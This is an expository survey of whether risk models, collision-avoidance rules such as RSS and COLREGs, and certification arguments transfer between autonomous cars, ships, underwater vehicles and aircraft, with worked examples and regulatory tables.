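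The scores are low partly because forty-three of the models estimate the risk in a particular region or waterway, which gives little reason to describe the inside of a ship. A more basic obstacle is the lack of data, since eleven models rely mainly on accident records and autonomous ships had none. Thieme and colleagues thought that some of the structures could be a starting point, especially those that combine fault trees with Bayesian networks (diagrams of how causes influence one another's probability). The risk factors and their probabilities would still have to come from experts and tests. They expected transfer at the weakest of the strengths described earlier.

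Their literature search ended in November 2017, but later work is consistent with their findings. DNV (2022) developed a dedicated risk-assessment tool for autonomous ships, with its own hazard analysis, for the European Maritime Safety Agency. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA to Develop a Bayesian Network-Based Software Risk* (2023) combines both hazard-analysis methods because traditional models concentrate on hardware. Tam and Jones found that existing models for ship safety and for autonomous cars did not adequately represent cyber-threats to autonomous vessels.

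### The same fault in open water and under ice

Even for a single machine, the danger of a fault depends on where the machine is operating. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) covers 67 faults from the trials and missions of Autosub3, the successor to the vehicle lost under the Fimbulisen. Experts estimated the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of Autosub3 in each of four environments. The table summarises the answers of eight outside experts on 63 of the faults. Its averages across experts are calculated from the individual means in the paper.

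| Environment | Mean probability of loss per fault | Range of the experts' means |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2.2% | 0.2% to 7.2% |
| Coastal water | 2.7% | 0.3% to 9.8% |
| Sea ice | 11% | 1.7% to 28% |
| Ice shelf | 26% | 7.1% to 39% |

On average, the experts judged a fault to be about 12 times as dangerous under an ice shelf as in open water. They disagreed widely about the increase, which one put at about fivefold and another at 150-fold. Brito and Griffiths therefore sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a separate model for each group. Both groups put the chance of losing the vehicle above 80% if a loose line wrapped around the propulsion motor under an ice shelf.

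The kinds of fault also changed from one vehicle to the next. Mechanical problems accounted for 1 of 50 faults on Autosub2 but 20 of 67 on Autosub3. Some of the difference may come from the severe tests the team ran on the newer vehicle. Even a small modification could add a fault. After the team removed an upward-looking sonar, Autosub3 headed off uncontrollably. The two groups estimated that this fault would lead to loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf in 65% and 78% of cases.

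To get from faults to missions, Brito and Griffiths adapted the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The probability of surviving to distance *r* is

*S*(*r*) = ∏<sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub> < *r*</sub> (1 − *P*(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*n*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the distance at which fault *i* occurred and *P*(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the judged probability that it leads to loss. In the ordinary estimator, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of cases still under observation, here the missions that got at least that far. With 40 such missions, a fault with an 80% chance of causing loss lowers the survival estimate by 2%. The same fault judged at 2% in open water would lower it by only 0.05%.

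In the optimists' model, the vehicle's probability of survival under an ice shelf drops by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only 2 in the next 70. Many faults appear early, so the team could reduce the risk by monitoring the vehicle for some distance before sending it under the ice.

This mattered for the 2009 expedition to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The smallest programme without sea ice had three 60 km missions in open water and three under the ice shelf. Optimists estimated a 26% chance of losing the vehicle and pessimists 56%, while its owner would accept no more than 10%. Brito and Griffiths calculated that 28 km of monitoring would bring the risk within that limit if they also excluded the faults of an actuator that engineers had since redesigned.

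Anyone who deletes a repaired fault from the data assumes that the repair introduced no new ones. In trials in March 2007, Autosub3 spent most of the mission going round in circles because a newly designed rudder actuator overheated and seized on its first use. This failure is a good example of why, as Twomey (2025) argues in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, hazard identification for crewless ships has to continue throughout a system's life.

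Autosub3 completed three missions under the glacier before its collision avoidance failed 55 km into the fourth. The vehicle struck the ice but reached the rendezvous point. Three experts from the operating institution put the chance of loss from such a fault at 58%, and Brito and Griffiths added this estimate to the model. They then estimated a 5% risk of loss for each of two further missions, with 100 km under the ice and 48 km of monitoring.

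Their fitted curve gives that figure only if the monitored 48 km count towards the 100 km. If the vehicle travels 100 km under the ice after the monitored stretch, the curve gives about 8% per mission and 15% for both together. The estimates may also leave out causes that never appear in a fault log. Loh, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations*, write that existing analyses tend to neglect organisational factors. The owner authorised the two missions and Autosub3 returned from both, but its return was likely at either level of risk.

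## Do collision-avoidance rules carry over between road, sea and air?

Hazard analysis mostly concerns the machine and its surroundings, but when two vehicles meet, each also depends on what the other does. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from swerving into it, so a specification that ruled out every possible collision would not let the car drive at all. Traffic rules limit what each road user may do, which reduces what the others have to allow for.

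### Careful driving as a formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical version of such limits for cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They based its five rules on the duty of care, the tort-law principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver should also be careful where the view is limited, and avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

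Each rule becomes a condition on positions and speeds, with a "proper response" for the moment the condition fails. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a gap of at least

*d*<sub>min</sub> = max{0, *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*a*<sub>max</sub>*ρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *ρa*<sub>max</sub>)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)},

where

- *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
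- *ρ* is the rear car's response time,
- *a*<sub>max</sub> is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time,
- *b*<sub>min</sub> is the least it must then brake, and
- *b*<sub>max</sub> is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The formula sets the minimum gap as the rear car's stopping distance, allowing for some acceleration before it reacts, minus the front car's stopping distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 s for the reaction time *ρ*, 2 m/s² for the rear car's maximum acceleration *a*<sub>max</sub>, 4 m/s² for its minimum braking *b*<sub>min</sub> and 8 m/s² for the front car's maximum braking *b*<sub>max</sub>. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the rear car covers 8.4 m before it brakes and 100.7 m while braking, and the front car covers 48.2 m, so the gap has to be about 61 m. Most of that gap comes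 from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both braked at 8 m/s², 10.5 m would be enough.

When the gap shrinks to *d*<sub>min</sub>, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to react. It must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is too short. The formula already allows for the worst case of this sequence, so the rear car cannot hit the front one during it. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks, so the proof covers the whole journey.

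The proof depends on several features of road traffic. Lanes give "in front" and "beside" a clear meaning, and RSS mathematically straightens curved roads to preserve that meaning. The proof also assumes that other drivers never brake harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. Setting that limit very high would be safer, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, and the gap in the example would grow to 109 m. Finally, the proper response ends in a stop if necessary, which RSS treats as safe.

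Even on roads these assumptions can fail. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that a change in the environment can put cars in danger even if each has followed RSS. In its example, the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² while the front car is still on dry road, so the safe gap is about 360 m. The rules themselves may also be flawed. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations and found that it permits a car to facilitate an accident.

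RSS can handle many nearby cars at once because, on a road with parallel lanes, the response to each one only limits the car's movement, and the car can obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on how they wrote the rules. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The rules at sea do create such conflicts.

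### Give-way and stand-on vessels

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), a 1972 convention, classify encounters by the direction from which one vessel approaches another. Two power-driven vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard (right). If their paths cross, the vessel with the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other is the stand-on vessel and must keep its course and speed. An overtaking vessel gives way to the one it passes.

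Under Rule 8, reproduced in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), changes of course or speed should be large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other vessel, and a series of small changes should be avoided. A turn at sea therefore also signals the ship's action to the other vessel. A controller that made many small corrections, as a car's does within its lane, could keep a safe distance and still break the rule.

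The same rule asks for "good seamanship", and Roche, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that Rule 2 allows departures from the other rules where the ordinary practice of seamen requires them. There is no formula for either standard. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* describes a debate over whether crewless ships can strictly comply with such provisions, but IMO's code for autonomous ships now requires them to comply with the COLREGs.

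COLREGs Rule 17 limits the stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course. According to *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), the stand-on vessel must manoeuvre once the give-way vessel can no longer avoid the collision alone. This is close to the RSS rule that a car must avoid any crash it can safely avoid.

The COLREGs define encounters for two vessels at a time. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship being overtaken by one vessel while another crosses from starboard. The ship has to keep its course for the overtaking vessel and turn away for the crossing one. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision first, but they do not specify which of the two duties the ship should break.

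Lercher and colleagues let a regulator rank the concerns it can and leave the rest unranked. Software then works out each vessel's priorities in a given encounter and looks for a set of courses where no vessel could better meet its priorities by changing only its own course. In seven test encounters with up to four vessels, they showed that every remaining rule violation was unavoidable, since either the rule conflicted with another duty or no available manoeuvre would have satisfied it. Because the method depends on this ranking, the regulator decides part of what mariners call seamanship.

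### "Well clear" in the air, and no rule under water

Aviation's right-of-way rules resemble those at sea. In the United States, aircraft that meet head-on each turn right, and when two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the other's right has priority. The other aircraft may not pass over, under or ahead of it unless "well clear". According to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), an aircraft with the right of way should not have to manoeuvre to stay safe, and if it does, the other aircraft has already failed to yield.

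Human pilots judge for themselves what "well clear" means, but software needs a numerical definition. Under the US standard for large drones, a drone is no longer well clear of another aircraft when the two are within 450 feet (137 m) of each other in height, on course to pass within 4,000 feet (1.2 km) horizontally, and about 35 seconds or less from their closest approach.

Airliners also carry a last-resort collision-avoidance system that ships and cars generally lack. TCAS II and its successors, the ACAS X family, track nearby aircraft through their transponders and tell the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends.

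ACAS X is an example of transfer between embodiments. Its developers compute the best advice in advance from a model of how aircraft move, and store it in large tables. ACAS Xa serves airliners, and ACAS Xu serves large drones. Some of these drones climb too slowly for vertical advice to be enough, so ACAS Xu can also advise turns. The developers used the same method for both but had to recompute the tables. Lercher and colleagues note that ACAS X evaluates aircraft in pairs and relies on heuristics to combine the results.

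Checking an aircraft against the written rules is harder. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Webster and colleagues used model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to test whether the controller of an uncrewed aircraft followed some of the Rules of the Air. Formalising all the rules would have been impractical.

It is also unclear whether the priorities used for crewed aircraft should apply to drones. In a simulation of shared airspace, *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) found the fewest losses of separation when drones and crewed aircraft were both responsible for avoiding each other. At sea, by contrast, when two vessels are crossing, the rules initially make only one responsible for avoiding the other.

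No general international rule determines which vessel gives way under water. The COLREGs apply to vessels on the water and rely largely on what their crews can see, so they are useful to an underwater vehicle only at the surface. Navies try to keep their own and allied submarines apart by assigning them areas and depths, which works only if they share their plans. In February 2009, a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided while submerged in the Atlantic. Operators of research vehicles can also separate them by area, depth or time. A controller moved from a ship to an underwater vehicle would therefore have no general give-way rules to follow while submerged, and would have to rely on the mission plan to avoid other vessels.

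### From motorway rules to marine rules

The most direct attempt to move traffic rules between sectors comes from the Technical University of Munich. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, began with German motorways. They combined German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and consulted lawyers. Temporal logic is a notation for what has to be true at every moment, or at some moment within a time limit. The rule on following distance, slightly simplified, is

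G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ no recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance),

where G means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and". The terms inside the brackets are predicates, statements that software can check against recorded positions and speeds.

Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, then built a marine version on the software that checked the motorway rules. Althoff had worked on both. They covered power-driven vessels in deep, open water with good visibility. With their settings, the rule for a give-way vessel in a crossing is roughly

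G(crossing lasts 60 s ⇒ F<sub>120 s</sub>(turn to starboard) ∧ F<sub>180 s</sub>(crossing resolved)),

where F means "at some moment within the time shown", counted from the start of the encounter. The logic and the checking procedure carried over, but most of the predicates did not:

| Motorway predicate | Marine predicate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle drives faster than another | Same comparison of speeds | Reused |
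| Vehicle does not reverse | Speed is not negative | Requirement kept |
| Other vehicle is in the same lane and in front | Other vessel lies in the front, right, left or rear sector | Replaced |
| Gap exceeds a distance based on braking | No collision within 300 s if both hold course and speed | Replaced |
| Speed is within limits set by signs, visibility and vehicle type | Speed is at most 20 m/s, a typical engine limit | Replaced |
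| None | Vessel has turned at least 20° to starboard | New |
| None | Stand-on vessel has stayed within 10° of its course | New |

The predicates that depended on lanes or brakes had to be replaced with ones based on the angle between the vessels and the time until they would collide.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. About 63% kept a safe distance and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Krasowski and Althoff tested theirs on about 1,300 vessels in three areas off the US coast, using January 2019 records from AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their positions. On average, 98% of these vessels obeyed every rule.

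This does not show that mariners are more law-abiding than drivers, because a vessel automatically satisfies the crossing rule if it never meets a crossing vessel, and ships on the open sea have plenty of room to stay apart. The results also depend on the chosen parameter values. For two vehicles at 100 km/h, the motorway study's settings require a gap of 10 m, compared with 61 m under Hasuo's values for RSS.

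Krasowski and Althoff left out the last-minute manoeuvre because the COLREGs specify it too loosely. Their later work, *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), adds an emergency rule and an order of priority among the rules. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which examines how to monitor such rules under uncertainty, still covers encounters between only two vessels at a time.

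### RSS in an air corridor

RSS itself has been applied to aircraft, but only in airspace that closely resembles a road. In *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors*, Pruekprasert and Nakadai (2025) apply it to air taxis and drones in a reserved corridor, which serves as the lane that RSS needs. The corridor has a single one-way track, and the vehicles' positions vary only along its length. They cannot fly backwards or overtake.

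The formula is also applied differently than on a road, where RSS usually checks the gap while the car is moving. Operators submit their vehicles' planned entry and exit times for the corridor, and the method calculates how far apart those times must be.

Pruekprasert and Nakadai compare RSS with a fixed minimum separation, for which they cite 152.4 m. The fixed distance prevented collisions as long as every vehicle kept to the corridor's speed limits, but could not guarantee safety if one went faster. Because the RSS distance grows with speed, RSS covered that case too, but it required longer gaps and could reduce traffic. With Hasuo's values for cars, the RSS distance passes 152 m at about 165 km/h.

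Braking to a halt, as a car would, is harder to carry over to aircraft. The corridor has a minimum speed above zero, so an aircraft that stopped would break that rule. A multirotor could at least hover there, but a fixed-wing aircraft could not.

There seems to be no published version of RSS for ships. Its formula for following distance would be safe if it used ships' stopping distances instead of cars', but it would keep ships farther apart than necessary. The steam tanker that needs 4,650 m to stop would have to stay about 3.9 km behind a cargo ship that can stop in 720 m, although the tanker could turn aside within 1,350 m.

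### Two craft crossing at right angles

Suppose craft A is heading north and craft B is heading west, approaching from A's right, and they will collide if neither acts. If they are cars, they are travelling at 50 km/h towards a German junction without signs. If they are ships, they are travelling at 15 knots, and if they are aircraft, at 230 m/s.

| | Road | Sea | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives way | A | A | A |
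| How A gives way | Brakes, and stops if necessary | Turns clearly to starboard and passes behind B | Turns or changes height, staying well clear |
| What B does | Goes first, but is ready to brake | Keeps its course and speed | Continues |
| Last resort | Either brakes or swerves | B manoeuvres too | One climbs and the other descends |
| When A has to act | 30 m from the junction | About 4,500 m from B | Before they are 11,400 m apart |
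| Time left | 2 s | 7 min | 35 s |

The car's distance uses Hasuo's values for RSS, and the ships' distance comes from Krasowski and Althoff. The aircraft row applies the drone standard's 35 seconds to airliners.

The same party gives way in every column, but the duties that go with giving way differ, so a developer can't assume that the rule transfers. Suppose ship B runs software that came from a car, and it slows down as a precaution after ship A has already turned to pass 500 m behind it. If B averages a fifth less than its original speed over the next seven minutes, it will be about 650 m short of where A expected it to be, and the two ships may collide. Slowing down is considerate at a road junction, but here it breaks B's duty as the stand-on vessel to keep its speed, and it makes A's manoeuvre dangerous.

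A similar mismatch caused a mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at roughly right angles. Their collision-avoidance systems directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, but an air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. They would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the systems or both had followed the controller. International procedures now direct pilots to follow the system when it conflicts with the controller.

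### Duty of care or convention?

The similarities between these rules suggest a shared underlying duty of care. Neither RSS nor the COLREGs let the party with priority carry on into a collision that it could safely prevent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) illustrates the RSS right-of-way rule with a car that should yield even though it has priority. The rules at sea and in the air also tend to give priority to the less manoeuvrable craft. Power-driven vessels usually give way to sailing vessels, and aeroplanes give way to gliders and balloons. An engineer could apply that principle to a new kind of craft without waiting for a new rule.

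Vessels meeting head-on need a convention for which way to turn, because a duty of care does not specify a direction. Right is as good as left, provided both vessels choose the same. If 95% of vessels turn right and 5% turn left, independently of one another, then in 9.5% of meetings one will turn right and the other left, which takes them towards the same side of the water. In 1840 Trinity House, the London maritime authority, drew up a rule that crossing steamships should alter course to starboard. British ships still turn right to pass head-on traffic, although British cars keep left. TCAS II uses an even more arbitrary convention. If two aircraft choose the same vertical direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

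Accident records are consistent with both views. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 collisions that found violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. A crew that broke the rules may have been careless, or its violation may have surprised a careful crew on the other vessel.

The duty of care seems to transfer only in the weakest of the three forms, as a list of things to show: that the vehicle keeps a safe distance, behaves predictably and acts when others fail to. The vehicle has to follow the existing conventions of the medium it will operate in, even if different ones would suit its dynamics better. Some choices look like conventions but have physical reasons, such as turning to avoid a collision at sea and braking to avoid one on the road, and these depend on the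 vehicle's physical characteristics.

A seaplane follows the rules of the air in flight. Once it is on the water, the COLREGs require it in general to keep well clear of all vessels and, if there is a risk of collision, to follow the same steering rules as they do. Touchdown therefore changes how the operators of nearby craft expect the seaplane to behave, even though its pilot, engine and controls stay the same.

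## Can a certification argument be reused in another sector?

An engineer who has worked out a new machine's safe region, fallback, hazards and traffic rules still has to persuade an authority that the machine is safe enough to use, usually with a safety case. Writing a safety case takes a lot of work, so developers would like to reuse as much as they can from a sector that already has good ones.

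### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A safety case has four kinds of element. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle". The evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, calculations or service records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough, often by splitting the claim into smaller ones. The context is the set of conditions under which all of this holds, such as a dry road and a speed of at most 100 km/h.

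Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is usually at the top (*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2025).

The context is easy to lose in a transfer, because the argument tree still looks complete if somebody copies the claim and the test results but leaves out the note about the dry road.

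A safety-case pattern is an argument with slots, for example "the [machine] detects [obstacles] in time to [respond] in [conditions]". The developer fills the slots and keeps the rest. Patterns are meant to make reuse easier, but there is little evidence from complex systems that they do. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) notes that researchers sometimes validate patterns on simple examples, such as part of a safety case for a simplified airbag controller. It also notes that some patterns depend heavily on one way of designing the system.

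### "Detects obstacles in time", for a car and a ship

For the example claim, "in time" means that at every permitted speed *v*

*R* ≥ *v*·*t*<sub>c</sub> + *D*,

where *R* is the range at which the sensors reliably detect the obstacle, *t*<sub>c</sub> is the time the software needs to confirm the detection, and *D* is the distance the machine needs for its response. The argument rests on four smaller claims:

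1. The list of obstacles includes everything the machine could hit in its operating conditions.
2. *D* is right for the heaviest load and the worst permitted conditions.
3. The sensors achieve *R* and the software achieves *t*<sub>c</sub>, with an acceptable rate of misses.
4. The machine notices when conditions have reduced *R*, and slows down or starts its fallback.

The car from the earlier examples needs 69 m to stop from 100 km/h. If its software takes 0.3 s to confirm a detection, the car travels another 8 m, so *R* has to be at least 77 m. If tests at night show that the sensors reliably detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at 120 m, the claim holds. If heavy rain halves that range to 60 m, the claim fails at 100 km/h, but it holds again if the car slows to about 86 km/h and its tyres grip as well as before.

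The 300-metre tanker, travelling at 15 knots, needs up to 1,350 m to turn away. IMO's radar standards allow automatic tracking up to three minutes to predict a target's motion, and the tanker covers about 1,390 m in that time. *R* must therefore be at least 2,740 m. The standard radar range for a typical channel marker is 3,700 m in clear conditions, so the claim holds here too.

If rain and waves halve the radar's range to 1,850 m, slowing down helps the tanker much less than it helps the car, because it shortens the distance covered during tracking but hardly shrinks a ship's turning circle. The tanker would have to slow to about 5 knots, and at that speed a large ship may no longer respond well to its rudder.

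| Slot | Car | Ship | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Pedestrian in dark clothing | Channel marker | Replaced |
| Response | Brake to a standstill | Turn away | Replaced |
| Distance for the response | 69 m | 1,350 m | Recalculated by a different method |
| Time to confirm | 0.3 s (assumed) | 3 min | New number |
| Sensor and range | Cameras and lidar, 120 m (assumed) | Radar, 3,700 m | Replaced |
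| Conditions that reduce the range | Rain, darkness, low sun | Rain, waves | Partly kept |
| Remedy when the range falls | Slow down a little | Slow down a lot, or use another fallback | Has to be argued again |
| Evidence | Track tests, recorded drives | Sea trials, recorded radar data | Replaced |
| Required miss rate and integrity level | Set for the car | Set for the ship | Set separately |

The inequality and the four smaller claims can be reused in another sector, but nearly all the details that fill them in change. This is the weakest of the three levels of transfer, in which only the structure carries over.

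For the ship, even the structure of the argument is incomplete. Howard, Chilcott and Parkin, in *Unmanned and autonomous maritime*, a paper for the 2020 International Naval Engineering Conference, point out that currents and tides move obstacles on the sea bed, whereas road agencies quickly clear large obstacles from roads. A ship's forward radar cannot detect a shoal, so the safety case needs another branch to show that the chart is up to date, the ship's position is correct and the water is deep enough. A developer who asks what the ship could hit when working on the first of the four claims will find this gap, but one who only translates the car's list of obstacles may miss it, as the Ariane 501 engineers missed an assumption that had been harmless on the previous rocket.

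### UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE

Several published methods help developers write such cases. UL 4600, a US standard first issued in 2020, specifies what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must include. According to Howard and colleagues, the developer must list the credible failures of every safety-related part, record the initial risk of each hazard in a log, and identify the safety-related communication with people. Independent assessors then judge the case, and their experience informs later editions of the standard.

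UL 4600 is intended to be technology-neutral, and most of its requirements would make sense for a ship. A shipbuilder could use the standard as a checklist but would have to compile a new list of failures. Howard and colleagues expected manufacturers to find the standard excessive for simpler driver-assistance systems.

The University of York has published two related methods. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, such as the network that recognises obstacles. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage provides an argument pattern and lists the evidence the argument needs. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages, which start with the system's operating context and include how it behaves outside that context.

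A developer can use SACE to derive a safety requirement and AMLAS to structure the argument that a trained network meets it. For the tanker, SACE might lead to the requirement that the ship detect a channel marker at 2,740 m or more. AMLAS takes the requirement as given, so if somebody had carried over the car's 77 m by mistake, the developer could still complete all six AMLAS stages and produce a well-supported argument for a detector whose range is far too short for the tanker.

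AMLAS has had some testing in more than one sector. Markus Borg and colleagues used it to write a safety case for an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. Richard Hawkins and colleagues used it for a satellite system that detects wildfires. Both used the same stages and patterns, with different hazards, data and tests. These were demonstrations by researchers, some of whom had developed the method. They show that people can fill in the patterns for different machines, but not whether a certifying authority would have accepted the results.

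### Reusing documents across sectors

The most ambitious attempts involve reusing the evidence itself. EXCROSS, an EU-funded project, compared safety research in road, rail, air and sea transport, which have separate standards. Its researchers identified two ways to save effort: sharing the steps and tools of certification, and designing components that authorities in several sectors could certify.

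OPENCOSS, another EU project, worked on tools and a common certification framework meant to let developers reuse evidence and arguments between cars, aircraft and trains. A related project, SafeCer, looked for shared procedures and reusable certified components. EXCROSS presents both projects as success stories, though it describes only their aims. It also notes that the cross-sector projects did not include shipping, and that no international body existed to certify anything for several modes of transport at once.

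In 2017, Alejandra Ruiz and colleagues, some of whom had worked on OPENCOSS, reported a fuller test that involved moving an execution platform (the computer and basic software on which applications run) from railways to avionics. They mapped the requirements of the railway standards onto those of the avionics standards, then used the map to identify which certification documents an avionics developer could reuse and where new work was needed. The participating practitioners judged that the approach could reduce costs.

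This case study is probably the best evidence that certification material can be reused across sectors. But a computer does much the same thing in a train as in an aircraft, so the study provides little evidence about arguments that depend on how the whole vehicle moves, such as those about stopping distance. *Towards a Cross-Domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (2021) has a similar focus on software, but only outlines a process that developers in aerospace, rail, healthcare and other industries could share.

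EXCROSS found common ground in safety assessment. All four modes of transport identified hazards, assessed risks and chose remedies in roughly the same way, close to a method that EUROCONTROL had developed for air traffic. In-service records were harder to share. Aviation defines lost separation precisely enough for software to count every case. Roads and shipping had no equally clear definition of a near-collision, so they could not directly adopt an aviation tool that collects such events. A safety case that relies on counting near-misses after launch would have the same problem.

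### Sharing a vocabulary

Standards writers have extended the operational design domain (ODD) from roads to aviation and shipping. WMG reports that in 2024 BSI published a vocabulary for describing the ODDs of new kinds of aircraft, which built on its 2020 vocabulary for road vehicles. Road regulators have also drawn on aviation for safety management systems (the procedures a company uses to find and control its own risks) and for ways to check simulators.

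To suit ships, the ODD needed to be combined with the operational envelope that maritime specialists also use. WMG listed agreement on how the two fit together among its next tasks. In IMO's code, the envelope describes the whole ship, while each autonomous system has its own ODD. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship can continue within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and does not have to start its fallback.

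This difference would matter when reusing the earlier argument for automated trucks, in which leaving the ODD leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a ship's camera system left its ODD at dusk while the radar still worked well, the truck's rule would make the ship abandon its voyage for no good reason. The argument works for a ship only if the developer replaces the truck's ODD with the ship's envelope, even though IMO's code also contains the term "ODD".

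WMG's report on its own programme shows that standards bodies have adopted the vocabulary, but it does not measure whether the shared terms led to safer designs or quicker approvals.

### Comparisons and workshops

Most other cross-sector work consists of comparisons and advice. Howard and colleagues, who worked for a supplier of naval control systems, took four headings from SAE's vocabulary for cars (operating conditions, driving task, fallback and object detection) and applied them to ships. All four headings were usable, but what belonged under them differed. A car might operate for up to ten hours a day, while a crewless vessel may have to run for weeks without maintenance. A car that hesitates for several seconds on a motorway may cause a crash, but a ship in open water usually has more time to respond.

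The part of their comparison that says a modern car is certain to have a driver who can take over is now out of date. By 2025, fleets in China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis, according to an International Energy Agency report cited in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Their main recommendation was that shipping agree on a single scale of autonomy before developing safety standards, because Lloyd's Register alone had two scales, one with seven levels and one with six. IMO has since adopted its code without numbered levels in its definitions. The code applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function separately, even when a crew aboard does the rest.

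The workshop series that began in Trondheim in 2019 held its fifth meeting in Kraków in 2024, with 30 participants from 23 organisations. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems*, report that risk analysis methods have a lot in common across sectors. The participants also noted that ships and trains both respond slowly to commands, so their controllers have to predict far ahead. Tracks and supporting infrastructure make this easier for trains, but ships mostly lack such aids. A ship developer who borrowed a railway argument about long stopping distances would therefore need a substitute for the signalling system.

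In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, the environment and civil aviation, met in Manchester to discuss inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement on the kinds of evidence a safety case should contain: simulation, physical tests, hazard analysis, and proof that a person can intervene effectively. Specific concerns varied by sector and included collisions for ground robots, cybersecurity for drones and ageing batteries for nuclear robots.

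One of the meeting's four examples was a pair of underwater robots that inspect the poles of a pier and pinch them with grippers to check their condition. A robot surfaces if its battery runs low or a fault occurs. The group discussing this example wanted the safety case to distinguish inshore from offshore conditions and to show that the robots could adapt to both. Nobody at the meeting built such a case or transferred one from another sector. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose developing a reference case with reusable patterns, which developers could adapt to each project.

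*Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman, 2022) reviews aircraft, ships, trains, medical devices, nuclear plants and autonomous weapons for lessons that road regulators could borrow. One gap it identifies is the lack of specific guidance on whether a learning system may change its own safety-critical behaviour in service, or only offline under human supervision. It recommends learning from the other sectors but warns that not all the findings will translate readily to roads. Like the two workshops, the review helps a developer decide what to try but does not test the ideas itself.

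### The rules in 2026

A developer also has to fit the argument to the rules of the new sector. These rules are at very different stages.

| Rules | Status | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| IMO code for autonomous cargo ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Risk assessment, and proof of meeting the code's functional requirements |
| UN Regulation No. 185 for driverless vehicles | Approved by vote in June 2026; objections possible until the end of January 2027 | Safety case and audited safety management system |
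| EU drone rules | In force since the end of 2020 | Nothing in advance for low-risk flights, a risk assessment for medium-risk ones, full certification for the riskiest |
| EU proposal on machine learning in aviation | Published for comment in November 2025 | Evidence about the data, training and human role |
| US drone rules | Part 107 in force since 2016; Part 108 proposed in August 2025 | Compliance with fixed limits under Part 107; the manufacturer's declaration of compliance under Part 108 |
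| FAA roadmap on artificial intelligence | Published in 2024, not binding | Nothing yet |

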